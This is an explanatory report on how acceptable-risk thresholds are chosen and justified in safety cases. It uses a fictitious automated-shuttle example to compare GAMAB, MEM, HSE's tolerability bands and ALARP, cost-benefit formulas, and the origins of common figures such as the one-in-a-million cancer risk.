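# Choosing the acceptable-risk threshold in safety arguments

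## What the acceptable-risk threshold is and where it enters a safety argument

An acceptable-risk threshold, often written α, is the largest probability or rate of a stated harm that the people responsible for a system will tolerate. A typical threshold might be one pedestrian death per ten million operating hours. The threshold is used in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

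*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links their growth to three disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Companies in rail, aviation, medicine, defence and the car industry now write safety cases too, and some developers of large AI models have included them in their safety policies. The definition depends heavily on the word "acceptably", which α quantifies.

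### The shuttle example

The calculations from here on use a fictitious case. A town of 50,000 people has 100 automated shuttles. Each drives 3,000 hours a year and has about 10 encounters with pedestrians an hour. The operator's target is at most 1e-7 pedestrian deaths per operating hour, the one death per ten million hours given above. The operator allots half of the target to misses by the detector, the machine-learned component that finds pedestrians in the sensor data, and half to violations by the planner, which picks the path and speed. One miss or violation in 1,000 ends in a death. None of these numbers describes a real service, and 1e-7 is not a recommendation.

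The same target looks quite different in other units. The fleet drives 100 × 3,000 = 300,000 hours a year, so 1e-7 deaths per hour is 0.03 deaths a year, or one in about 33 years. Spread over 50,000 residents, that is 6e-7 per resident per year. The fleet has 3 million pedestrian encounters a year, so it is also 1e-8 per encounter. One death in 33 years is an average, and the first could happen much sooner. If deaths occur independently at this rate, the chance of at least one in the first ten years is about 26%.

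### Where α stands in the argument

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A very small tree for the shuttles looks like this:

- Claim: the shuttle service is acceptably safe for pedestrians in this town.
  - Claim: the service causes fewer than 1e-7 pedestrian deaths per operating hour.
    - Evidence: detector error rates on recorded encounters, simulated drives, logs from supervised operation.
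  - Claim: 1e-7 pedestrian deaths per operating hour is an acceptable rate in this town.
    - Support: a principle for tolerable risk, a comparison with the buses that the shuttles replace, a decision by people with the standing to make it.

More test drives can support or refute the factual claim that the risk is below α, but they have no bearing on whether α is acceptable. An operator could have excellent evidence that the rate is below 1e-7 but no reason for choosing 1e-7 as the threshold, and the top claim would then not follow.

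Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, make much the same separation for spacecraft. They describe a risk target as a policy tradeoff, the level of risk that someone deems justifiable for a class of missions. The target also determines how rigorous the analysis has to be and when developers can stop giving up performance for safety. On the factual claim, they call it "too simplistic" to take a risk estimate at face value and compare it with a threshold, because nobody can launch enough times to demonstrate that the risk per launch is very small.

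Written safety cases tend to reduce the claim about acceptability to a side note. Hawkins illustrates his method with an insulin infusion pump whose top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". A context note defines "adequately safe" to mean that the makers have followed the relevant guidance and reduced the risk of every hazard as low as reasonably practicable (a British legal standard, ALARP for short). In the notation Hawkins uses, a context note defines the terms of a claim, while separate branches of argument and evidence support the claim. A reviewer who follows those branches therefore checks each hazard against the standard without seeing any argument for the standard itself.

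This may be reasonable for a pump, because a regulator has already settled the standard and the note points to it. It is harder for systems that have no settled standard. *Risk acceptance*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, treats acceptance of the remaining risk as a separate objective. It notes that some regulatory regimes have very clear criteria, while other cases may need a more ad hoc justification. Many systems that use machine learning are in the second group.

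Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that authors repeatedly leave the criteria for acceptability underspecified. Their remedy includes a template for threshold decisions in which the choice of threshold gets a separate "normative" argument and its own documentation. That seems right, but one of their short illustrations doesn't explain its threshold. In it, an organisation has a risk threshold of 0.25 and a system has a risk score of 0.18, so they conclude that the system is acceptable for deployment.

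Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers have to decide together how much remaining risk they will tolerate, and an engineer may well have no authority to decide it alone. This changes who writes the part of the case that defends this value judgment, but the case still has a gap if that branch is left empty.

### Five things that give the number a meaning

A threshold of "1e-7" is meaningless without a specified harmful event, its severity, an exposure unit (what the threshold is counted per), a group of people or a fleet over which to sum the risk, and a decision on whether the probability is a frequency or a degree of belief.

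How strict a threshold is depends on which event it limits. If one failure in 1,000 ends in a death, a limit of 1e-7 deaths per hour allows 1e-4 misses and violations per hour, or 30 a year across the fleet. Applying the same 1e-7 to misses and violations would be a thousand times stricter. Lee and colleagues define the event in two different ways in their main case study, in which an AI model replaces one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human–AI pairs 2.8%. The study compares its 5% acceptance threshold with a quantity Δ, which is the difference between the pairs (−0.2%) in one place and the human–AI rate itself (2.8%) in another. The system passes under both definitions, but a system that was inconsistent 8% of the time would fail if the 5% capped the rate and pass if it capped the increase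 over humans.

Severity needs separate treatment because risk has more than one dimension. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each made up of something that can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad the result would be. Collapsing the triplets into one number loses information. The top claim of *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), written for a hypothetical AI assistant, is that large-scale harm stays below a threshold "in expectation", meaning on a probability-weighted average. An expectation of 0.03 deaths a year could describe a service that kills one pedestrian every 33 years or one that kills ten in a single crash every 333 years. People might accept one of these services and refuse the other. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) offers a way to keep the distinction,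 in which the analyst assigns a value to each band of consequences before combining that value with a frequency. Someone then has to defend the choice of values as well.

Exposure units are a particular problem in robot planning. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the probability of collision at each time step of a plan. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *U-OBCA*, set a separate limit for each obstacle at each time step. With *U-OBCA*'s limits, a 20-step plan past five obstacles would have 100 separate allowances. At 1% each, they add up to 100%, so the limits by themselves don't guarantee that the probability of a collision over the whole plan is below 100%.

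The unit can also differ between a formula and its explanation. *CORA* (2026), a method for restraining AI agents that operate a phone, bounds the average of a loss that equals one when the agent carries out a harmful action and zero otherwise, including when it holds the action back. A setting of 0.01 means that at most 1% of all proposed actions are both harmful and carried out, but *CORA* explains it as no more than 1% of autonomous actions being harmful. If the agent holds back half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful and the guarantee would still hold.

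A threshold also has to specify whose risk is counted. At 1e-7 deaths per hour, the shuttle fleet causes an expected 0.03 deaths a year. Ten times as many shuttles at the same hourly rate would cause 0.3, and the operator would still meet its target. The figure of 6e-7 per resident understates the risk to people near the shuttles, because it averages over residents who never go near one. If only 5,000 residents walk along the routes, their risk is 6e-6 each. A complete threshold probably needs limits for both the town and the most exposed person.

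Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) distinguish two meanings of "probability". One is a limiting relative frequency, which describes variation in the world, and the other is a subjective probability, which describes a person's lack of knowledge. Aven (2010), in *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk*, explains that an assessor who gives an event a subjective probability of 0.1 is as uncertain about it as about drawing one particular ball at random from an urn of ten. The terminology is inconsistent, and Kaplan listed the competing terms in a table headed "Linguistic Chaos".

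For the shuttles, the distinction determines whether they meet the target. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the true rate is 1e-8 deaths per hour and gives the other 10% to a rate of 1e-5, perhaps because the detector may fail in snow. The most likely rate is a tenth of the 1e-7 target, but the average over the assessor's beliefs is about 1e-6, ten times the target. The threshold therefore has to come with a statement of which of the two it limits.

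Some thresholds apply only to how strongly a developer believes that a system is unsafe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), on tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour, derives such a threshold from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay release unnecessarily. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. These odds don't measure the share of outputs that are harmful or of users who are injured. Unlike most thresholds, this one has a visible reason behind it, but someone still had to choose the figure of 100.

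### Other quantities called α

Researchers in several fields use α for different quantities, and the usual values differ by orders of magnitude. The table lists the name and symbol this report uses for each quantity from here on.

| Quantity | In plain words | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated accident rate (α) | The service may cause at most this many deaths per hour of operation. | 1e-7 (shuttle target) |
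| Violation probability of a chance constraint (ε) | The plan may break its safety condition with at most this probability. | 0.05 |
| Tail level (τ) | The planner averages the losses in this worst fraction of cases. | 0.05 |
| Conformal miscoverage rate | The method's sets of answers may miss the true answer this often, on average. | 0.10 |
| Statistical significance level (δ) | The test may pass a system whose risk is really too high at most this often. | 0.05 |

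Only the accident rate directly sets how much harm is tolerable. A tail level only determines which cases go into an average, so somebody must still decide how large that average may be. A significance level describes the reliability of a test. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), on choosing settings for a trained model, separates tolerated risk from test reliability. The user supplies the tolerated level of risk, and the statistical procedure handles the uncertainty about whether a given setting meets it.

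Some papers reverse the scale. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) sets α at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, apparently the share of cases in which the constraint must hold, so a higher α is stricter. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) writes the tolerance as ε and gives the example of a deadline met in at least 95% of scenarios. Both conventions are used for tail risk. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define α as the worst fraction of a model's responses, so lowering it makes the model more cautious. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization for Long-Term Contract vs. Spot Allocation Decisions* (2025), on selling electricity, averages the lowest 1−α of profits, so lowering α makes the seller less cautious. The tender study by Lee and colleagues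 sets the confidence level α at 0.95 and the acceptance threshold δ at 5%, which is close to the reverse of the table. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses α for the tolerated error in a model's stated confidence and gives 0.01 to 0.03 as a realistic range.

A value chosen for one of these meanings can be dangerously high when used for another. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) presents a method that lets a language model answer only when its error rate stays under a limit, and tests it with six limits from 0.05 to 0.30. Those limits are sensible for exam questions, but an operator who used the lowest, 0.05, as the detector's allowed miss rate per encounter would be allowing 150,000 misses a year and, at one death per 1,000 misses, 150 deaths.

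These fields don't have a ready rule that the operator could borrow, either. Liu and colleagues think a universal level for tail risk is unlikely because applications and users differ, and the electricity study finds "no clear rule" for setting the level.

The operator therefore has to justify α, and the order of the work matters. The first step is to choose a principle for tolerable risk, because without one the operator has no standard for testing numbers inherited from older industries. The operator then identifies the rules that bind the system, which may fix part of the answer, and divides the target among hazards and components. The next step is to check whether the available evidence can support the level, which is possible only once the earlier steps are done. If it can't, the operator can gather more evidence or restrict the service. Raising α until the tests pass would make the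 acceptable number of deaths depend on the size of the test budget. The last step is to write the threshold record, which states what α is, what it counts, and who chose it, when and why.

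## Principles for setting a tolerable level of risk

The shuttle operator needs a reason for choosing 1e-7 deaths per hour over, say, 1e-6 or 1e-8. Regulators in older industries have had to justify such choices for decades. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes three criteria that regulators start from. An equity criterion gives everyone a right to some level of protection, usually through a cap on individual risk. A utility criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. A technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

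None of these criteria works well everywhere. HSE notes that equity criteria can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, and that utility criteria put no upper bound on anyone's risk. A technology criterion could oblige a furniture maker to keep its factory as clean as a drug manufacturer's. The principles that engineers and regulators use mostly combine these criteria, and the thresholds they produce for the shuttle service differ by a factor of about a hundred.

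### Comparison with the existing system (GAMAB)

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, describes it as the French rule for guided transport such as railways. The overall risk of a new system must be no higher than that of any equivalent existing system. The promise that an automated vehicle will be at least as safe as a human driver has the same form.

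The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that the shuttles replace 25 buses, which drove a combined 75,000 hours a year and killed three pedestrians in 40 years. That is three deaths in 3 million hours, or 1e-6 per hour, ten times the shuttle target. The shuttles are smaller and drive four times as many hours to carry the same passengers. At 1e-6 per hour they would kill 0.3 pedestrians a year, compared with 0.075 for the buses. Keeping yearly deaths at the old level requires a threshold of 2.5e-7 per hour.

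Death rates from human driving provide other baselines. If people in the town drive 5 million hours a year and kill an average of one pedestrian a year, the rate is 2e-7 per hour. If drunk, speeding or distracted drivers cause half of those deaths in a tenth of the hours, the rate for everyone else is about 1.1e-7 per hour. An operator could defend any of these four baselines, and the loosest is nine times the strictest.

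With only three deaths, the 95% confidence interval for the bus rate is also wide, from about 2e-7 to 3e-6 per hour. A longer record would narrow it, but HSE warns that a long period can include accidents that developed differently from the ones of interest, while a short period can miss representative ones.

A serious objection to GAMAB is that it ignores who bears the risk. Haugen and Rausand point out that "globally" allows the distribution of risk to change, so a service that killed fewer passengers but more pedestrians than the buses could still pass. The operator can address this by comparing the risks to passengers and pedestrians separately. GAMAB also treats the old risk as acceptable merely because people lived with it. Haugen and Rausand partly answer this by reading "at least" as a demand for continuous improvement, but a system exactly as dangerous as its predecessor also satisfies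 the wording. A better defence is that people have experienced the old risk, and that the comparison doesn't require anyone to put a price on a death.

### Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)

The minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) principle, which Germany applies to transport systems, doesn't require an earlier system for comparison. Haugen and Rausand define endogenous mortality as deaths from "technological facts", including work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself and sport, although the term suggests natural causes. In developed countries this death rate is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, and the principle sets that minimum at 2e-4 per person per year. A new transport system may add at most 1e-5, a twentieth of that minimum.

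About 5,000 residents walk along the shuttle routes. If a 1e-5 risk of death per year is tolerable for each of them, the tolerable total is 0.05 deaths a year. Dividing that by the shuttles' 300,000 hours a year gives a threshold of 1.7e-7 per hour, which the operator's target of 1e-7 meets.

However, these residents' exposure varies around the average of 600 encounters a year each. Someone who lives beside the busiest stop might meet a shuttle 16 times a day, or about 6,000 times a year. At the target rate of 1e-8 deaths per encounter, that person's risk is 6e-5 a year, six times the MEM allowance. Reducing it to the allowance of 1e-5 would require a threshold of 1.7e-8 per hour.

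The main weakness of MEM is that it limits the risk from each new system but not the number of systems. Twenty systems that each added 1e-5 would double the minimum death rate. The fraction of one twentieth also has no obvious justification, and the limit doesn't depend on the system's benefits. A defender of MEM could reply that few people are fully exposed to twenty new systems, and that a limit based on the safest age group is small compared with the risks everyone else runs. These replies support having a cap of this kind, but they do little to support 1e-5 in particular.

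### HSE's tolerability bands and ALARP

HSE's framework divides risks into three regions. An annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE regards an annual risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups and usually doesn't require further action. Risks between these limits are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

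HSE first published the framework in 1988. It says on its website that the principles haven't changed and that it still relies on them, but that the framework is not guidance for the companies it regulates. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues observe in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that many companies use it anyway.

For the 5,000 residents along the routes, the public limit corresponds to 1.7e-6 deaths per operating hour and the lower line to 1.7e-8. At the target rate, each resident's risk is 6e-6 a year. This is in the middle region, where the operator must still reduce the risk further if reasonably practicable, even after meeting the target. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007) calls it a common misconception that a risk in the middle region is automatically ALARP.

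The test for how far an employer must reduce risk comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble a safety measure would take, and may leave the measure out only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that the case was a personal-injury claim and predates the criminal statute that HSE now enforces.

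HSE has no formula for deciding when costs are in "gross" disproportion to benefits. Its nuclear inspectors start from the rule of thumb that costs of up to three times the benefits are proportionate for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the test to a chemical plant that could explode, killing 20 people and injuring 340. The chance of an explosion is 1e-5 a year and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE multiplies the number of deaths, and the number of injuries of each type, by a money value (£1,336,800 for a death, in 2003 prices), the yearly chance of an explosion and the plant's remaining years. These add up to £9,283, the value of eliminating the risk. With a disproportion factor of 10, it might be reasonable to expect the company to spend about £93,000 to eliminate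 it.

The shuttle operator can do the same calculation. Suppose an extra sensor would halve the risk, preventing 0.015 deaths a year. That benefit is worth 37,500 a year if a death counts as 2.5 million. A sensor that costs 60,000 a year would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but with a factor of 2 the operator should fit it, because the cost is below 75,000.

The upper limits can be criticised as far too lenient. Lewis reports that HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it roughly matched the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. He calculates that a person would need to make 116 hang-gliding flights a year to reach it. At the public limit, the shuttles could kill one of the 5,000 residents every two years. HSE concedes that the limits "rarely bite", and even in construction the death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438.

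HSE says it based its limits on the activities that are hardest to control, and that most of the pressure to reduce risk comes from other requirements. Inspectors first expect operators to follow established good practice, whatever the estimated risk, and a cost-benefit analysis alone can't justify doing no more than that. This works less well for a machine-learned pedestrian detector, because new hazards often have no established good practice, so the operator has to rely more on cost-benefit analysis.

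### Cost against harm

The calculation can also produce α directly. Suppose that every cut in the death rate by a factor of e (about 2.7) costs the operator k a year. Let N be the operating hours per year and L the money value placed on preventing a death. Apart from a constant, the yearly cost of safety measures plus the expected harm is

C(α) = k·ln(1/α) + α·N·L.

The first term rises as α falls and the second term shrinks. Setting the derivative, −k/α + N·L, to zero gives

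α = k/(N·L),

and this is a minimum because the second derivative, k/α², is positive. With k = 75,000, N = 300,000 and L = 2.5 million, the optimum is 1e-7. At that point the expected harm is 0.03 deaths a year, worth 75,000, which is the same as k.

If L rises tenfold, the optimal α falls tenfold, and vice versa. If a death is valued at 25 million, the optimal α is 1e-8, or one death in 333 years, and the operator pays an extra k·ln(10), about 173,000 a year. If a death is valued at 250,000, the optimal α is 1e-6, or one death in about three years.

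Published values do differ by about this much. Haugen and Rausand give 1 to 15 million US dollars as the common range. If the shuttle figures are also in dollars, going from the low end of that range to the high end is enough to lower the threshold from 2.5e-7 to 1.7e-8.

A threshold α that is too lax costs more than one that is too strict by the same factor. If L is 2.5 million, a threshold ten times too strict raises the total cost by about 105,000 a year, while one ten times too lax raises it by about 502,000. An operator who is unsure of the inputs should therefore lean towards the stricter value.

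An early model of this kind concerned Dutch dikes. In February 1953 a storm flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, and the government appointed a commission to prevent a repeat. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. Statistical work had since shown that flood heights have no practical upper limit, so a dike of any height left some chance of a flood.

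Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, asked how high the dikes should be. In his simplest model, the building cost rises linearly with the height of the dike and the yearly flood probability falls exponentially, so each increase of a fixed size divides the probability by e, as each payment of k does for the shuttles. He minimised the sum of the building cost and a fund large enough to cover all expected future losses. The optimal flood probability is the yearly interest on the cost of dividing the probability by e, divided by the value of everything a flood would destroy. This is the same formula as k/(N·L), written with different variables.

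Many of his inputs were uncertain. With the most pessimistic plausible value for every input, he got a height of 6.73 metres. He considered about 6 metres reasonably safe, and the existing height was 4.25 metres. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, reported that the formula was still in use fifty years later.

Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* also corrects it. When the economy behind the dikes grows, the standard should control the expected yearly loss, so the flood probability has to fall over time. The same applies to the shuttle formula. The optimal number of deaths per year is α·N = k/L = 0.03 whatever the fleet size, so if the fleet doubles, the hourly threshold should halve. This assumes that k stays the same as the fleet grows, which is plausible for software but less so for sensors.

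There are several reasons to distrust the result. Nobody knows whether each e-fold cut costs the same, and for a machine-learned detector later cuts may well cost much more. Van Dantzig acknowledged that an expected loss ignores how widely losses could vary. An operator who already wants 1e-7 can probably find values of k and L that produce it, and the values in this example were chosen that way.

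The defence of the formula is that any choice of α implies a value of L. An operator with these costs who picks 1e-7 for some other reason is still treating a death as worth 2.5 million, and one who picks 1e-6 is treating it as worth 250,000. Using the formula at least makes that value explicit, so other people can object to it.

### Limits on accidents with many deaths

The formula treats one crash that kills ten people like ten crashes that kill one each, but societal risk limits often treat them differently. These limits are usually lines on an FN diagram, which plots how often accidents kill n or more people against n. A simple version is F(n) = F(1)/nˢ, where F(n) is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents with at least n deaths and s is the steepness of the line.

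If the shuttles are allowed 0.03 fatal accidents a year, a limit with a steepness of 1 allows a crash with ten or more deaths once in 333 years. That falls to once in about 1,050 years at a steepness of 1.5 and once in 3,333 years at a steepness of 2. The operator would also have to decide whether deaths on several streets in one morning count as a single accident if one faulty software update caused them all.

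HSE says an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. It derived this limit from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different risks, such as crushing in a sports crowd.

Lewis found that national upper limits on tolerable risk differ by a factor of more than 100. He also shows how a company could set its own limit, based on how often it could have accidents of a given size before the reaction of shareholders, regulators and the public threatened its survival. His example allows an accident that kills ten people every 10 years and one that kills 100 every 300 years, which gives a steepness of about 1.5. The threat to its survival is a reason for the company to care about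 large accidents, but it is little guide to what the people at risk should accept.

A steepness above 1 also makes a death in a large accident count for more than a death in a small one, so the operator might spend money on preventing a rare ten-death crash when the same money would have saved more people at ordinary crossings. Van Dantzig's work on floods suggests a possible justification. He argued that losses rise faster than the flooded area because, beyond some point, the country lacks the resources to feed and rehouse people and reclaim the land. A shuttle crash wouldn't overwhelm a town in this way, so the operator would need another reason for a steep line. The public reaction to disasters may be one, since HSE does give weight to it.

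### Weighing benefits against the rights of individuals

The table collects the thresholds for the shuttle service, in pedestrian deaths per operating hour.

| Principle | Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | Buses, same rate per hour | 1e-6 |
| GAMAB | Buses, same deaths per year | 2.5e-7 |
| GAMAB | Careful car drivers | 1.1e-7 |
| MEM | Average resident along the routes | 1.7e-7 |
| MEM | Resident beside the busiest stop | 1.7e-8 |
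| HSE public limit | Average resident along the routes | 1.7e-6 |
| HSE lower line | Average resident along the routes | 1.7e-8 |
| Cost against harm | L = 2.5 million | 1e-7 |
| Cost against harm | L = 25 million | 1e-8 |

The choice of whom to protect matters as much as the choice of principle. The formula gives 1e-7 whether the risk is spread over 50,000 people or falls on a few who live beside a stop, and some philosophers object to it for this reason.

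In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) calls it a myth that decisions should weigh total risks against total benefits. In his view, this requires a "disregard of persons". His example is a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh its health risks, although the neighbours bear all of those risks and get only a small share of the benefits. He notes that risk analysts routinely let one person's gain outweigh another's loss without consent, which mainstream economists don't do.

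Hansson proposes instead that everyone has a prima facie right (one that holds unless something overrides it) not to be exposed to risk by others. Apart from exceptional cases, only the person's own interest should override it. The operator would therefore have to show why this particular pedestrian may be exposed, and the service's benefit to the town wouldn't be enough.

People often benefit from the same activities that endanger them, so such a right need not forbid everything that puts someone at risk, such as driving a delivery van. HSE gives the example of electricity, which exposes each person to a risk of death of about one in a million a year but saves many more lives through light, heat and life-support machines. If the shuttles cut pedestrian deaths from 0.075 a year to 0.03, the change is probably in the interest of most people along the routes, including those who never ride.

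The resident beside the busiest stop may not benefit and could be at greater risk than before. HSE's framework partly deals with this by capping individual risk and comparing costs and benefits below the cap. That seems better than the formula alone, but it doesn't fully answer Hansson, because a cap shows only that the resident's risk is limited, not that the resident gets anything in return. The operator could do more for this resident by moving the stop or slowing the shuttles there than by tightening α for the whole fleet.

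### Whether very small risks can be ignored

A de minimis level is a risk so small that a regulator chooses not to consider it. It differs from the largest risk the regulator would accept. A commonly proposed de minimis level is a one-in-a-million annual chance of death.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues against ignoring risks below a fixed probability. She examined defences of the practice from decision theory, ontology and epistemology, and concluded that most fail because they rest on the tacit assumption that probability alone can determine whether a risk is acceptable. She prefers to weight risks, costs and benefits according to different ethical criteria.

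The shuttle numbers support her. The town-wide average risk is 6e-7 per resident per year, so a regulator with a de minimis level of one in a million would ignore the whole service, including the risk of 6e-5 to the resident beside the stop. If every town resident had a risk of exactly one in a million, one person would die every 20 years on average, and twenty such services would kill one person a year.

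Weinberg, in *Science and Its Limits*, defends a de minimis level for exposures that also occur in nature, such as radiation. He argues that humanity has survived the natural level, so a comparatively small man-made addition should be acceptable, and that nobody could measure its effect. He admits that the level will be "somewhat arbitrary", but thinks that without one there would be endless, fruitless arguments that benefit only lawyers. He also considers treating very rare accidents, below about 1e-9 a year, as acts of God for the purpose of compensation.

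Hansson gives a reason to doubt that an undetectable effect is harmless. He imagines 1,000 people exposed to each of two chemicals. The first causes a rare liver cancer in 0.5% of them, and every victim can be identified. The second raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, which harms just as many people, but nobody can tell who they are.

Weinberg's argument from nature also doesn't apply to shuttles, because shuttle crashes have no natural background rate and their victims are easy to identify. He is more convincing on the practical point that a regulator can't examine every hazard, so some cut-off helps it decide where to look first.

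HSE's lower line is closer to this practical use. Companies must still take reasonably practicable measures when a risk is below it, and HSE sometimes intervenes. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, but HSE took firm enforcement action because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

### Who should decide

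The operator knows most about the costs and the evidence, but it pays for the safety measures while pedestrians bear the risk. It therefore has a financial reason to prefer a low L and a lenient baseline. *Risk criteria* (2017), from the risk consultancy DNV, describes numerical criteria as the organisation's own judgement, "guided but not determined by technical advice". This is right about the limits of technical advice, but relying on the organisation's own judgement is less satisfactory when most of those at risk are outside it.

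Experts don't have a special claim to set the threshold either. Hansson argues that their role is to investigate facts and options, and that it is rational for the public to count the possibility of expert error as part of the risk. Van Dantzig, who did the mathematics himself, reached a similar conclusion. He couldn't find an acceptable figure for human lives, so he proposed multiplying the value of the goods behind the dikes by a more or less arbitrary factor. He wanted "the responsible authorities rather than ... scientists" to choose that factor. He also warned that part of the decision was already hidden in the choice of the uncertain constants.

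The people exposed to the risk have the strongest claim to be heard, but neither individual vetoes nor a town-wide vote would work well. If each of the 5,000 residents along the routes had a veto, one refusal would stop a service that made nearly all of them safer. A town-wide vote would let the other 45,000 residents outvote the people who bear the risk.

This leaves a regulator or an elected council to set the tolerable level of risk, provided it consults the people exposed and can be swayed by them. In one British case, consultation led to stricter rules than the statistics alone would have justified. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government's safety commission consulted on licensing companies that run adventure activities. The historical death rate was low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for activities such as nuclear power and explosives.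 The public supported licensing anyway, and it became law in 1996.

For the shuttles, it would be sensible for the operator to supply k, the fleet hours and the evidence, and for the council to set L, the baseline and the cap on individual risk after hearing from people along the routes. The council should do this before anyone calculates α, because once the operator has a number it wants to meet, each of these inputs can be adjusted until the formula produces it.

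## Where the usual numbers came from and why the reasons are missing

Choosing α by one of these principles takes data, arithmetic and consultation, so people are tempted to copy a number from an older field instead. Three numbers have spread especially widely: a one-in-a-million chance of cancer, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and one day of electricity shortage in ten years. Anyone who copies one of them also relies on the reasoning behind it. People who looked for the reasoning behind the cancer and electricity figures found that somebody had assumed them or believed them to be reasonable. The aircraft figure was calculated, but one of the inputs is a guess.

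### One in a million for cancer risk

American regulators have used a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million (1e-6) to decide how far to clean up hazardous waste sites and how much pesticide may remain on fruit. Kelly (1991), a toxicology consultant, tried to find out where the number came from in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*. She searched the literature and conducted an informal telephone survey, contacting the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Greenpeace, two former heads of the EPA, law firms and congressional staff, among others.

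None of the officials she reached at agencies that used the number knew its basis or could point her to a document that explained it. One guessed that it was the chance of being struck by lightning. Another guessed that regulators picked it because it was "doable", and a third had assumed that one in a million "sounded like such a nice phrase". Someone at a federal agency told her that she shouldn't be asking.

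The trail she found starts shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, when traces of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in the cranberry crop and the US health secretary advised people not to buy any. The health department then asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe, and at what levels. The institute's director asked Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician, to work out how many laboratory animals a safety test needs.

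The number of animals needed to test whether a substance is safe depends on what "safe" means. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of cancer, a test needs about 300 animals if the substance gives cancer to 1 in 100, and about 3,000 if it gives cancer to 1 in 1,000. Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan therefore needed a definition, and in their 1961 article they assumed, for discussion, that "safe" meant a 1 in 100 million chance of cancer. When asked how he had chosen this figure, Mantel replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

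The FDA took up the figure in 1973, in a proposed rule on drugs for farm animals. The law allowed no residue of a carcinogenic drug in meat, so the agency had to decide how sensitive a test for residues should be. It proposed 1e-8, from Mantel and Bryan. By the final rule in 1977, it had raised this to 1e-6, which it described as the maximum lifetime risk that is "essentially zero". Kelly gives no reason for the hundredfold increase. The FDA commissioner had asked the public to comment on the threshold, but the agency received only two comments on the proposal.

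The FDA meant 1e-6 as a screening level, below which it would not look further. According to Kelly, the agency distinguished "essentially zero" from an acceptable level of residue, though she cites the 1973 proposal for this, not the final rule. Other agencies still came to treat 1e-6 as the most risk they would accept. Kelly compares this to drivers mistaking one mile per hour for the highway speed limit because a regulator, unable to measure whether a car is completely still, counts anything slower than that as stationary.

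The EPA didn't apply the number consistently. Its 1990 plan for hazardous waste sites made 1e-6 a "point of departure" and gave 1e-6 to 1e-4 as the generally acceptable range. Its target risks for arsenic differed by a factor of a million. An earlier study of 132 federal decisions, which Kelly cites, found that regulators in practice accepted a risk of about 1e-4.

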